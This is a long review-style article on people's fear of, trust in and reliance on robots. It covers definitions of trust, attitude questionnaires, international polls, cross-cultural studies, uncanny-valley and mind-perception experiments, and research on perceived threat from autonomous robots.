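# Trust and fear in human attitudes toward robots

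## What does it mean to fear, trust or rely on a robot?

A robot is a machine with a body that senses its surroundings and acts in them with some independence. Robots first became common in factories, where fences kept most people away from them. They now also work in hospitals, on building sites and in homes, within arm's reach of people who never trained to use them. People fear robots, trust them, and think of them as servants or slaves, and one person often holds several of these attitudes. Psychologists and engineers study these attitudes in a field called human-robot interaction. Philosophers study them too, partly because it is unclear whether a word like "trust" means the same thing when applied to a machine. A practical disagreement underlies the research, over whether designers and governments should try to make people trust robots or whether fear of robots serves some useful purpose.

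Suppose a woman of eighty-four can no longer get out of bed alone, and her family buys a robot that lifts her into a chair. If she fears the robot, she stiffens as its arms come near and asks to wait for her daughter. Fear is an unpleasant emotional response to something that seems dangerous, with an urge to get away from it. It can survive good evidence of safety, so she may be afraid even though she knows the same model has lifted her neighbour every morning for a year. Distrust is the expectation that the robot will fail or do harm, and it can be quite calm. If she distrusts the robot, she sends it away or allows the lift only while a nurse stands ready to stop it. She relies on the robot when she acts on the expectation that it will work, and she might do so while gripping the bed rail, because nobody else is coming before noon. If she also trusts it, she is confident enough that it will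 lift her safely to let go of the rail.

A person can fear a robot and still rely on it. Trust can also vary by task. A patient can trust a robot to lift her but not to count out her pills.

Most research on trust in machines starts from a definition by two engineers, Lee and See (2004). *Trust in automation* defines trust as a person's attitude that someone or something else, which can be a machine, will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. The woman's goal is the chair, she cannot inspect the motors, and a fall could break her hip. Without that vulnerability, the word "trust" seems out of place; few people would speak of trusting the robot to lift a laundry bag. Hannibal (2022), in *The Trust-Vulnerability Relation*, argues by conceptual analysis that vulnerability is a precondition of trust, and then looked for it in an online scenario in which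 a robot helps a customer shop for clothes. Even there people felt vulnerable, and how vulnerable they felt correlated with how much they trusted the robot. Lee and See's definition will serve as the working one, though philosophers dispute whether it describes real trust or only confident reliance.

The main rival to Lee and See's definition in the research literature comes from the organisational scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. They treat trust as an intention, while Lee and See treat it as an attitude. *Trust Us*, a paper on trust in artificial intelligence, connects the two by describing the intention as the result of a person weighing her attitude against the risk she perceives. The woman may think equally well of the robot over a thick carpet and over a stone floor, but be willing to let it lift her only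 over the carpet.

In Lee and See's account, beliefs about the machine shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude and reliance is the behaviour. An operator who trusts an automatic system may still not use it, because there is no time to switch it on or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. People may also be willing to use a system they do not trust. Ruan, Betta and colleagues (2025), in *First Responders' Perceptions of Semantic Information for Situational Awareness*, asked 22 emergency workers, including firefighters and medics, how accurate a robotic system's descriptions of a scene would have to be. On average they wanted 74.6% accuracy before they would trust the descriptions, but only 67.8% before they would find them useful. The sample is tiny and the gap is small, but by these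 averages, respondents would find a system that is right 70% of the time useful without trusting it.

A robot's trustworthiness consists of the qualities that make trust in it correct. For people, Mayer and his colleagues listed ability, benevolence and integrity. Lee and See adapted the list to machines as performance (what the machine does), process (how it works) and purpose (why someone built it). People can judge these qualities only from signs, so *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) separates actual from perceived trustworthiness. A soft voice and slow arms can improve a person's impression of a robot, but they don't repair a worn joint. Researchers call trust "calibrated" when it matches what the machine can do, and "warranted" when it rests on good evidence.

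### Calm without trust, doubt without distrust

Fear and trust are better understood as separate attitudes than as two ends of one scale. Someone who has stopped being afraid of a robot may still be far from trusting it, just as most people are unafraid of many things they would never trust to carry them.

People can be unafraid of robots without trusting them. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 students at Virginia Tech responded to statements about robots in general before working with a four-legged robot on mock construction jobs. Most rejected "Robots scare me", but only about a third agreed that "Robots can be trusted", and a majority chose the neutral answer. Students who volunteer for a robot experiment are probably more at ease with robots than most people, so these proportions are a poor guide to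 the general public. That doesn't as easily explain the gap between the two answers. The neutral answer is reasonable, since the statement doesn't specify what the robot is supposed to do, and a sensible person might want to know that first.

Having no trust in a robot is also different from distrusting it. On the day the robot arrives, the woman has no expectation about it either way. She might ask to see it lift a sandbag, and a few good lifts could win her over. Someone who already distrusts the robot watches the same lifts and still expects one to go wrong, so the maker has to overcome that belief as well as supply evidence.

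Scharowski and colleagues tested whether people's answers divide in this way. They studied artificial intelligence more broadly than robots, using a self-driving car, which is a robot in the sense used above, and a chatbot, which is not. In an online experiment, 1,485 people watched videos of both. Each person saw one system behave well and the other badly. In the bad versions, the car seemed not to slow for a pedestrian at a crossing and the chatbot said the sky was brown. The viewers then filled in the most widely used trust questionnaire in the field. Jian, Bisantz and Drury, who published it in 2000, had treated its twelve items as a single scale running from distrust to trust. That model fitted the new answers poorly. A model with separate factors for trust and distrust fitted clearly better, though it too missed one of the usual targets for a good fit.

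The trust and distrust factors correlated at −0.70, so people who scored high on one mostly scored low on the other, and a sceptic could argue that the two are close to a single dimension. Negatively worded questionnaire items also tend to cluster together just because of their wording. Participants' emotions are better evidence that trust and distrust differ. Positive feelings while watching correlated with trust at 0.41 but with distrust at only −0.17, and these correlations should have been about the same size if distrust were simply the opposite of trust. The result supports the distinction but doesn't settle it, and by one count that Scharowski and colleagues cite, only 6% of papers on people and AI measure distrust at all.

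Researchers also use different terms for trusting a machine less than its capabilities warrant. Lee and See call this "distrust", while Kalluri (2026), in *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams*, calls it "undertrust". "Undertrust" is the better word because a person can trust a very good robot slightly too little without expecting any harm from it.

### What people say, what they feel and what they do

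Claims that people "trust" or "fear" robots rest on different kinds of evidence. The cheapest and most common is the questionnaire. *Exploratory Investigation into Influence of Negative Attitudes toward Robots on Human-Robot Interaction* (Nomura, Kanda and colleagues, 2006) describes one of the standard questionnaires, the Negative Attitudes toward Robots Scale (NARS). Its fourteen statements fall into three groups, covering encounters with robots, their influence on society, and robots with emotions. Respondents rate each statement, and the researcher adds up the ratings within each group. The 20 statements in the HRI Scale Database's *General Attitudes Towards Robots Scale (GAToRS)* (2024) separate personal comfort and unease from hopes and worries about society. To measure trust, many researchers borrow from the questionnaire by Jian and her co-authors. *RobotEQ 3.0* (2026), a project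 on household robots that adapt to their users, uses the average of four of its items.

| Questionnaire | Some of the statements | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| NARS | "I would feel very nervous just standing in front of a robot"; "I am concerned that robots would be a bad influence on children" | 1 to 5 |
| GAToRS | "Robots scare me"; "I can trust a robot"; "Robots can make life easier" | 1 to 7 |
| Trust items in *RobotEQ 3.0* | "The robot system is reliable"; "I can trust the robot system" | 1 to 7 |

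The statements are more varied than the names of the scales suggest. Being nervous in front of a robot is a feeling, while expecting robots to be a bad influence on children is a prediction about society that a person can make without feeling nervous. In the *RobotEQ 3.0* items, "reliable" expresses a belief about the machine, and "I can trust" expresses an attitude based on such beliefs. All four items are positive, so a low average could come from someone who distrusts robots or from someone who has no particular confidence in them yet. The old woman's family would learn little about the lift from any of these statements. The Robot Anxiety Scale, which *The persuasive power of robot touch* used, is more relevant because it includes an item about being concerned over what movements the robot will make.

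Questionnaire wording also works poorly with a new population. In *The Negative Attitudes towards Robots Scale and Reactions to Robot Behaviour*, Syrdal, Dautenhahn and colleagues gave the NARS to 28 people at a British university. They had to drop three of its fourteen statements before the rest were consistent with one another, including "The word 'robot' means nothing to me". Many researchers also don't use the standard scales. Of the studies reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% measured trust with the researchers' own questions, while 20.6% used a validated instrument.

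Feelings are the second kind of evidence. Researchers collect them through ratings of anxiety or eeriness during or just after an encounter, and sometimes through heart rate or skin conductance, which are hard to interpret because a racing heart has many causes. In *Understanding the Uncanny*, Strait, Floerke and colleagues (2017) found no sign that feelings closely follow attitudes. They showed 72 people photographs of 60 robots and humans for up to twelve seconds each. Viewers could press a key to remove a picture, and afterwards rated how eerie the figure was. None of the 48 correlations between NARS scores and reactions to the robots was significant, although a couple should have been by chance alone. Photographs are a weak substitute for a live robot, however. When Syrdal and colleagues used a live robot, they found that people who scored higher on the NARS items about actual encounters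 felt less comfortable close to it, with correlations around 0.45.

Responses to the same photographs show that behaviour needs interpreting as well. Viewers pressed a key to dismiss pictures of ordinary people about as often (37%) as pictures of figures that looked almost but not quite typically human (38%), but they gave different reasons. They mostly said that the ordinary people bored them, whereas nearly half the time they said that the odd-looking figures unnerved them.

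Behaviour, the third kind of evidence, includes how long someone hesitates before touching a robot, whether she follows its advice or hands it a task, and how much money she stakes on it in a trust game, where a player gives money to a partner in the hope of getting back a share of the gains. According to *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, a review of the methods, delegating a task or investing money is a clearer sign of trust than leaving a machine running, because the person actively takes on a risk. But as *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* notes, two people can both decide to rely on a system when only one of them thinks it trustworthy.

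Nomura and colleagues compared people's attitudes toward robots with their behaviour. Each of 38 Japanese students walked alone into a room with Robovie, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, and spoke to it. The robot asked for some recent news and then said "Touch me", while cameras recorded how long the students took to speak and to touch it. Students with more negative attitudes to encounters with robots took longer to start talking. Unexpectedly, those who worried more about robots' influence on society touched Robovie sooner. Each attitude accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in the delay, and an earlier version of the experiment had found no reliable link between attitudes and these behaviours.

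Studies also disagree about whether people's stated trust matches their behaviour. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites some research in which the two are closely related and other research in which they differ, which one team called the "trust reliance paradox". The difference may arise partly because people report more trust in a robot when the situation is hypothetical than they show when something is at risk, as *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) found. Hannibal's follow-up study suggests another part of the explanation. After a shopping robot committed a mild breach of privacy, how vulnerable people felt correlated only slightly with whether they would consider using it again. Those who would gave usefulness or entertainment as their reasons.

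People's feelings about a robot can differ from their judgements of it even within a single trust questionnaire. Heron and Lau (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people solve puzzles with a small talking robot that ran without a hidden human operator. In this pilot study, breakdowns in communication affected the emotional side of trust more than they affected judgements of the robot's reliability. So when a survey reports that some share of the public trusts robots, it matters a good deal whether respondents were rating their feelings or the robot's reliability.

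### One question or several?

Whether people should trust or fear robots involves three separate questions. The first is what attitudes people actually have, which surveys and experiments can answer within the limits just described. The second is what attitudes are justified. That depends on the robots and the companies behind them as much as on anyone's state of mind, since a whole population could be at ease with a dangerous machine. The third is what attitudes designers and governments should try to produce. Answering the second question does not automatically answer the third, because designers can change the robot as well as how people feel about it. Suppose the old woman trusts her robot, but a maintenance log she has never seen shows that its lifting motor slips. Her trust is not justified, and she should keep hold of the rail. The manufacturer could still respond either by frightening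 her into holding on or by replacing the motor.

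## How many people fear robots, and does culture explain the differences?

In the countries polled recently, roughly 30% to 50% of adults say that robots worry them. The share who are afraid is harder to establish because pollsters seldom ask about fear itself and often ask about robots and software in a single question.

Hexagon, a measurement technology company that also sells robots, commissioned the broadest recent survey of attitudes to them, which polled 9,000 adults and 9,000 children in nine countries in October and November 2025. *Robot anxiety is highest where robots are least visible* (2026) reports that 52% of British adults said "I feel worried (something might go wrong)" described how they feel about robots, compared with 44% in China, 35% in Japan and 29% in South Korea. These percentages cover only the adults, or about 1,000 people per country if every country contributed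 equally. Two samples of that size can differ by four points through chance alone, so the US, Brazil, Germany, China and India, which all fall between 42% and 45%, are effectively level.

Hexagon (2025) launched AEON, a humanoid robot for industrial work, four months before the poll. The company gains if readers conclude that people worry less about robots as they become familiar with them, and that factories are the right place for robots. This is a reason to check what the company infers from the percentages, though not a reason to think the percentages are wrong.

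### Worry, fright and lost jobs

Worry that something might go wrong is a weak sign of fear and may often be closer to mild distrust. But in the same poll, Hexagon's *People want robots in warehouses and factories not hospitals or schools* (2026), 38% of adults said having a robot as a colleague would be frightening, while 40% said it would be exciting.

It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. Hexagon defined a robot as a machine that carries out tasks on its own or with human guidance, and gave examples such as machines that deliver goods. Yet 56% of British adults and 76% of Chinese adults said they consider AI chatbots to be robots, so some of their worry could be about chatbots. Hexagon infers that British adults' worry must be about physical machines because 61% of them had used AI in the previous three months, but people can worry about things they use.

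The largest European survey, Eurobarometer's *Artificial Intelligence and the future of work* (2025), combines robots and AI by design. In April and May 2024, interviewers asked 26,415 people across the European Union how they viewed "robots and Artificial Intelligence" in the workplace, and 62% answered positively and 32% negatively. The interviewers' examples of robots were machines that operate alongside a surgeon and automatic tills in supermarkets. Few people fear automatic tills, so the 32% is a poor estimate of how many Europeans fear robots. The European Commission's *Commission survey shows that most Europeans support use of artificial intelligence* (2025) then presented the same answers mainly as support for AI.

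American polls on AI are even less useful as evidence about robots. When Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) asked 5,119 adults which technology first came to mind when they thought of AI, 29% named chatbots and only 8% named robots or science fiction. So most of the 52% of Americans who told Pew they are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (*Young adults concerned about AI*, 2026) were probably not thinking of robots. Researchers have also studied attitudes to robots far less than attitudes to AI in general. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, of which 14 were about robotics.

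Much larger shares of people expect robots to take jobs. In the European survey, 66% agreed that robots and AI steal people's jobs, twice the share with a negative view of them at work. Since 62% had a positive view, at least 28% of respondents must have held both opinions. The two are compatible, because a person can expect a machine to put others out of work and still be glad to have one herself. In a US survey by the advisory firm Breakwater Strategy and the pollster YouGov, people expected robots to start taking jobs within five years, though not their own, as Semafor reported in *Americans worry robots will take jobs, but not theirs*.

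Hexagon's poll also found a more common worry than job losses. Asked what concerned them about robots at work, 51% of adults chose hacking or misuse, while 41% chose replacement and 41% chose malfunction or physical harm. People who fear hackers are afraid of what other people might do with a robot, so making the robot gentler or more reliable would do little to reassure them.

### Does contact with robots reduce fear?

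Hexagon's main claim is that people worry most where they see robots least. British adults were the most worried and the least likely to have seen or used a robot in real life. But the company's two announcements give exposure figures only for the UK and China, and the published figures for South Korea conflict. The figure is 50% in TechRadar's *What the UK’s robot anxiety reveals about how automation will scale* and 73% in Compare the Cloud's *Robot Anxiety Highest Where Robots Are Least Visible*. The TechRadar article, written by Hexagon's chief technology officer, also misnames three of the nine countries.

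| Country | Adults who feel worried | Adults who have seen or used a robot |
|---|---|---|
| UK | 52% | 30% |
| US | 45% | – |
| Brazil | 45% | – |
| Germany | 44% | – |
| China | 44% | 75% |
| India | 42% | – |
| Switzerland | 39% | – |
| Japan | 35% | – |
| South Korea | 29% | 50% or 73% |

China fits the claim badly. Its adults were the most likely to have seen or used a robot, yet they were as worried as Germans and more worried than the Swiss. If the 73% is right for South Korea, China and South Korea have nearly the same exposure but differ by 15 points in worry. China does stand out for excitement, with 81% of adults saying they were excited about robots' potential, so at least a quarter must have been both excited and worried. Exposure might raise excitement without lowering worry, but data from one country isn't enough to establish that either.

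Even complete figures for all nine countries would not show that exposure reduces fear. With only nine cases, a correlation would have to reach about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test. The countries also differ in wages, industry, government policy and how people tend to answer questionnaires, any of which could affect how much worry people report. Causation could also run the other way, with companies installing more robots where the public already accepts them.

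A less obvious problem is that a pattern between countries can be the reverse of the pattern among the people in them. Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of British people who have met a robot are worried, compared with 49% of those who haven't, and that the corresponding figures in China are 46% and 38%. People who have met robots are then more worried in both countries. But if 30% of the British and 75% of the Chinese have met one, the national totals are 52% and 44%, the figures Hexagon found.

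Comparing individuals avoids that problem. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* summarised an earlier European survey in which 82% of people with experience of robots viewed them positively, compared with 60% of people without it. Experience may not explain the difference, because people who already like robots are more likely to buy a robot vacuum cleaner or take a job that involves robots. Koetsier (2026), in *People Don’t Want Humanoid Robots … Until This Happens*, reports a survey in which 78% of people were negative about humanoid robots, but 88% of the few who had met one had a good experience. Those few may also have been enthusiasts already, for example visitors to a technology fair. A person can also enjoy a demonstration and still not want the machine at home.

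The best evidence on whether experience with robots makes people more comfortable with them comes from Finland. *Affective Attitudes Toward Robots at Work* (Savela, Latikka et al., 2022) surveyed the same 830 workers four times between autumn 2019 and spring 2021. Workers rated how comfortable they would feel using a robot as equipment and having one as a colleague, for a combined score from 2 to 14. Because the study followed individuals, it could separate differences between workers from changes in the same worker over time. Workers who had experience with robots scored 1.33 points higher than those who had none, after adjustment for income, personality and several other differences. But when workers who had never used a robot gained some experience during the study, their scores rose by only 0.32 points.

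So when a worker gains experience with robots, their attitude shifts by only about a quarter of the gap between experienced and inexperienced workers. Much of the rest probably reflects who ends up using robots. The estimate for experience may be too low, because the new users may have had only one or two encounters and years of contact might do more. It may also be too high if something else changed at the same time, such as a move to a better job. For comfort with a robot colleague, as opposed to a robot tool, the change within individuals was too small to distinguish from chance.

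An experiment could settle the matter by randomly choosing who meets a robot, then comparing them with the others some weeks later. None of these surveys did that. The kind of robot would matter too. Michael Szollosy, a robotics researcher quoted by Hexagon, says that fear often disappears when people meet a robot, "especially a small, friendly one". A robot strong enough to lift an adult out of bed is not small, and it may not seem friendly to someone seeing it for the first time.

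### Factory, home, classroom and sickbed

People's answers depend heavily on where the robot is and what it does. In Hexagon's poll, 63% of adults were comfortable with robots in factories and warehouses, 46% with robots in the home, 45% in hospitals and clinics, and 39% in classrooms. When asked whether they would prefer a human or a robot for particular jobs, 68% preferred a robot for lifting and moving heavy things, and about half preferred one for monitoring hazards and for cleaning shared spaces. Only 12% preferred a robot for looking after children or sick or elderly people, while 71% wanted a human.

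Robohub's *Europeans attitudes towards robots 2012* reported the same pattern in 2012. Europeans were most in favour of robots in space exploration and manufacturing and opposed them for care. They disliked the idea of a robot minding their children or elderly parents, or even walking the dog. The agreement between polls more than a decade apart, with different sponsors and questions, makes this one of the more secure findings about public attitudes. Biały and colleagues found a similar pattern for AI, which people tend to support where it adds to what humans can do and resist where it replaces human judgement.

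It is less certain why people accept robots most readily in factories. Hexagon attributes this to well-defined tasks and well-understood safety standards. A simpler explanation is that most respondents don't work in factories, so the robots there don't affect them. The American survey in Semafor is consistent with this. Most people would be comfortable with robots in a grocer's stock room or loading dock, where customers don't see them, but only 39% would be comfortable with them at the self-checkout. If people accept robots more readily when they are out of sight, Hexagon's advice to make them more visible could fail in some places.

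The figures on care are also less conclusive than they look. Getting the old woman out of bed involves both heavy lifting, which 68% of adults would rather leave to a machine, and looking after an elderly person, which only 12% would. Blay Whitby, a technology ethicist quoted by Hexagon, similarly says that most people refuse care from a robot but welcome technology that helps them stay independent at home, although it may be the same technology. The poll also asked people to choose between a robot and a human. It didn't ask them to choose between help from a robot now and help from a daughter at noon, which may be the woman's real choice.

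Comfort and worry can also coexist in these answers. In China, 63% of adults would be comfortable with a robot in the home, compared with 32% in Britain, but Chinese adults were only eight percentage points less likely to be worried.

In the Finnish study, workers who thought highly of their own professional ability were less comfortable with robots at work, while workers who grew more cynical about their jobs became slightly more comfortable. Savela and colleagues suggest that dissatisfied workers may see a robot as relief, while those who take pride in their jobs may see it as a competitor. Women were less comfortable than men with robots as tools, but there was no clear difference with robots as colleagues. Age made no difference in the Finnish study, but across Europe 74% of people aged 15 to 24 had a favourable view of robots and AI at work, compared with 54% of those over 55.

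### Have people become more or less afraid?

Europeans became less positive about robots between 2012 and 2017, according to earlier research that Savela and colleagues cite, but opinion about robots and AI at work hardly changed between 2017 and 2024. The positive share went from 61% to 62%, and the negative share from 30% to 32%. Eurobarometer changed the question between the two surveys, so small differences mean little.

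The share of Europeans who thought that robots and AI would destroy more jobs than they created fell from 74% in 2017 to 66% in 2024. It fell by 19 points in Germany but rose slightly in Belgium and Slovakia. The interviews took place in spring 2024, and AI has advanced so much since then that the answers may already be out of date.

In Finland, average comfort with using a robot as a tool rose from 3.64 to 4.07 on a scale from 1 to 7 between autumn 2019 and spring 2021, and average comfort with a robot colleague rose from 3.09 to 3.53. Savela and colleagues connect the rise with the COVID-19 pandemic, when machines that spared people close contact had an obvious appeal. That is plausible, but only one of the study's four rounds came before the pandemic, so the rise could have begun years earlier for other reasons. The figures also don't show whether the change lasted once people could meet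 freely again.

Meanwhile, Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in June 2026. This doesn't contradict the Finnish result, since it comes from a different country and a different question. Nor is growing concern about AI evidence of growing fear of robots.

### Do the Japanese accept robots while Westerners fear them?

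Many people believe that the Japanese are at ease with robots and that Westerners fear them. They usually attribute the difference to Shinto, a religion in which objects can have spirits, and to the heroic robots in Japanese comics. Joi Ito, a technologist, also attributes it to the Western history of slavery. These explanations assume that the difference exists, which should be checked first.

Hexagon's figures give the belief some support, since Japan and South Korea were the least worried of the nine countries. But the countries don't divide neatly into East and West. China was 15 points more worried than South Korea and only eight points less worried than the UK, and Switzerland was less worried than China or India. Differences within Europe are larger still. In the Eurobarometer survey, 86% of Danes viewed robots and AI at work positively, compared with 48% of Greeks and Portuguese,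 a 38-point gap that a theory about "the West" doesn't explain.

European countries rank differently from one question to the next. In Finland, 80% had a positive view of robots and AI at work, among the highest shares in the EU. Yet only 32% of Finns, the lowest share in the EU, agreed that these machines can be used to make accurate decisions at work, compared with 73% of Slovaks.

Some apparent effects of national culture may come from differences in education and income. Among Europeans who studied until at least the age of 20, 71% had a positive view of robots, compared with 42% of those who left school by 15. That 29-point gap is larger than the gap between the most and least worried of Hexagon's nine countries. Education can't explain everything, and age would predict the opposite of what is found in Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations. But a comparison of countries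 that ignores education and income will tend to overstate the effect of culture.

Smaller studies that compare Japan with other countries have produced contradictory results, which Diana, Kawahara and colleagues summarise in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (2022). In one study, Japanese participants were more worried about robots' effect on society than American and Dutch participants were. In another, Japanese participants accepted and trusted robots less than Germans did, but were no more anxious. Comparisons with Britain have found differences in both directions. Much of this research follows a review by Lim, Rooksby and Cross in defining culture as the values, norms and practices of people raised in a particular country. Nationality is easy to record, but a difference between two national samples could come from almost anything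 that differs between the countries.

Researchers have used familiarity to explain both lower and higher levels of worry about robots. Japan has many robots, so people there may have got used to them. Or, as Christoph Bartneck and his colleagues proposed, people who see many robots may understand their shortcomings better and worry more. Either could be true, but because familiarity can explain both results, it does not predict which one a survey will find.

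Diana and colleagues compared Dutch and Japanese attitudes in two online experiments with 320 participants in total. Participants completed the NARS, a questionnaire on negative attitudes to robots scored from 14 to 70, with higher scores being more negative. In the younger sample, the Dutch averaged 43.6 and the Japanese 38.0, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The gap was clearest in attitudes to robots with emotions. In the older sample, the averages were practically equal, at 36.1 for the Dutch and 36.3 for the Japanese, because the Dutch were more negative about encounters with robots and the Japanese were more negative on the other statements. So the Japanese advantage was small, and it appeared in a different part of the questionnaire in each sample.

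People may also give the answer they think others expect, so the researchers added an implicit association test, which measures reaction times. Participants sorted pictures of humans and robots, along with good and bad words, by pressing one of two keys. In some rounds robots shared a key with the bad words, and in others with the good words. In theory, people who sort faster when robots share a key with the bad words view robots less favourably than humans. A score of 0 means no preference, 0.15 a slight preference for humans and 0.65 a strong one.

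Both nationalities slightly preferred humans. The Dutch scored 0.33 in the younger sample and 0.25 in the older one, while the Japanese scored 0.19 and 0.29. The difference between the two nationalities was not statistically significant in either sample. Diana and colleagues cite an earlier comparison with a similar result, in which the Japanese reported warmer feelings toward robots than Americans did, but the two groups' reaction times showed much the same preference for humans.

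These results are weak evidence against a deep difference in attitude. Psychologists dispute how well such tests predict behavior, and preferring humans to robots is not the same as fearing robots. More than half of the Japanese recruits also left incomplete data, and those who finished may not have been typical. Dutch participants who stated more negative attitudes in the questionnaires also showed a stronger preference for humans in the reaction-time test, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.31, but there was no such relationship among the Japanese. The same NARS score may therefore mean different things in the two countries.

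The Shinto explanation has some indirect support. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2022), in *Different models of anthropomorphism across cultures and ontological limits in current frameworks*, asked 270 people from 27 countries whether they could accept ideas such as a spirit living in the sea. Such beliefs were related to how people described a humanoid robot, including whether they thought it had a mind or a spirit. In a second experiment, Western participants' perception of robots depended more on how far they treated the robot as human, while East Asian participants' perception depended more on whether they explained its behaviour through thoughts and intentions. Culture does seem to affect what people think a robot is. But Spatola and colleagues did not measure fear, and a person who believes that a robot has intentions might find it either good company or sinister.

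Affection for robots doesn't follow the stereotype either, and people can be calm about robots without being fond of them. Oliver Wyman's *Nearly half of German users consider household robots part of the family*, a study for manufacturers, found that 63% to 66% of Americans reported a strong emotional connection with household robots, compared with 28% to 38% of people in China and Japan. Fair treatment may follow another pattern, since Japanese participants in a cooperation experiment treated machines more like people than Americans did.

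## What makes people afraid of robots?

Researchers can use surveys to measure how many people worry about robots, but they need experiments to find out why. They have attributed the fear to the way some robots look, the feelings people imagine robots have, the jobs and status people might lose to them, and the many stories, told over a long period, in which robots turn on their makers. The same person can be afraid for more than one of these reasons.

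### Almost human

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as they become more humanlike, until they look almost human and become unnerving. People like them again only when they can no longer tell them from a person. Mori called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. Later tests of the idea produced conflicting results, partly because, as Strait and colleagues point out, many researchers used only a few robots, or computer-generated figures instead of real machines.

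Mori's proposal also does not explain why people react this way. A humanlike head on a metal body may be unpleasant because the parts don't belong together, or because the viewer can't decide whether she is looking at a person or a machine. Strait and colleagues chose their 60 photographs, ten of each of six kinds of figure, to distinguish between these explanations. The reasons in the last column come from only 23 of the 72 viewers.

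| Figure in the photograph | Average eeriness rating | Encounters the viewer ended early | Share of those endings due to feeling unnerved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical-looking robot | 2.50 | 30% | 8% |
| Robot with a humanlike head on a mechanical body | 6.09 | 46% | 52% |
| Android (a robot made to look like a real person) | 3.57 | 32% | 32% |
| Ordinary person | 1.26 | 37% | 3% |
| Person with a bionic prosthesis | 4.50 | 27% | 9% |
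| Person wearing black lenses over the whole eye | 6.05 | 48% | 51% |

Among the robots, the ones with mismatched parts did worst on every measure. Viewers misclassified these robots only 3% of the time, compared with 26% for the androids. Yet they found the androids much less eerie and dismissed them about as often as they did the plainly mechanical robots. So for robots, mismatched features seem to matter more than doubt about what the thing is. Strait and colleagues therefore advise makers to put mechanical heads on mechanical bodies.

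The pictures of people are harder to interpret. Viewers found the black lenses very eerie, but they also rated those faces as the most atypical, so either atypicality or doubt about whether the faces were human could explain the reaction. Strait and colleagues chose the lenses partly because films and television use them to mark characters as not human, so viewers may have learned the reaction there.

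Strait and colleagues' most doubtful inference is that getting used to robots is unlikely to reduce eeriness, which they conclude because eeriness was unrelated to viewers' existing attitudes. They didn't vary how often anyone met a robot, and attitudes are a poor measure of experience. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, cite their own earlier research in which people got used to an android's appearance after a few interactions.

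Finding a photograph of a robot eerie is also milder than being afraid of one. The old woman, for example, could dislike her robot's face and still expect the robot to lift her safely.

### Machines that seem to feel

A humanlike face may unnerve people because it suggests that the robot can feel. In *Feeling robots and human zombies*, Gray and Wegner (2012) built on research in which people judge minds on two dimensions, agency (the capacity to plan and exercise self-control) and experience (the capacity to feel and sense). They proposed that people expect machines to lack experience and become uneasy when a machine seems to have it.

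In one experiment, 120 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, watched a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a robot with a lifelike face. Some saw the face, while others saw Kaspar from behind, with only its wiring visible. On a scale from 1 to 5, average unease was 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also thought Kaspar more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning. However, both unease averages are close to "not at all", the bottom of the scale, and the face differs from the wiring in many ways besides how much feeling it suggests.

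In the second experiment, which involved no face, Gray and Wegner had 45 people read about a supercomputer, so the results concern artificial agents in general. Readers were hardly uneasy about an ordinary powerful computer (1.22) or one that could plan ahead and control itself (1.36). They were more uneasy about a computer that could feel hunger and fear (3.27). In a third experiment, a man who couldn't feel made people more uneasy (2.88) than a man who couldn't plan (1.98) or a normal man (1.88). These results fit the idea that people are disturbed when something lacks the kind of mind they expect it to have, or has one they don't expect.

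But one of Gray and Wegner's own checks fits the idea badly. They asked 28 other people how well words for feeling and for planning described typical humans and typical computers, and the gap between humans and computers was about the same for both sets of words. A computer that plans should therefore have surprised readers as much as one that feels, yet they were calm about it. Gray and Wegner answer that people already know of machines that plan, and that gut expectations can differ from considered ratings. Both replies are plausible, but neither was part of the original prediction.

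A robot's ability to plan may also unsettle people. In four online experiments by Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues (2020), people found robots eeriest when they could feel, less eerie when they could plan, and least eerie when they were only tools. Gray and Wegner acknowledge that monkeys show an uncanny valley too, which suggests that some of the reaction doesn't depend on beliefs about minds.

### Jobs, safety and being special

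Psychologists who study conflict between groups distinguish two kinds of threat, and Gray, Yam and colleagues apply the distinction to machines in *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*. A realistic threat endangers people's safety, jobs or resources, as when a warehouse worker expects a robot to take his job. An identity threat, which they call symbolic, endangers a group's values or its sense of what makes it distinctive. A chess player who feels diminished when a machine wins faces this second kind, even if he plays only for fun.

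People raise concerns about human identity without a questionnaire to prompt them. The psychologist Francesco Ferrari and his co-authors cite a study in which 900 Japanese people commented on videos of humanlike robots in everyday situations. Many feared that someone would use the robots for evil, or that robots would threaten human relationships and identity.

In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) tested whether a robot's independence produces these threats by showing Americans a video of robots doing various tasks. They presented the robots to some viewers as autonomous and able to disregard human commands, and to others as able only to follow commands. Viewers of the "autonomous" robots rated robots in general as more threatening in both ways, had more negative attitudes toward them, and were more opposed to robotics research. Both threats helped explain the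 negative attitudes, and realistic threat was often the stronger of the two.

The video combined autonomy with disobedience, so the experiment can't show which of the two alarmed people. A robot is autonomous if it works out its own route around the bed. The woman could reasonably fear a disobedient robot that keeps lifting after she has told it to stop, even if it never planned anything for itself.

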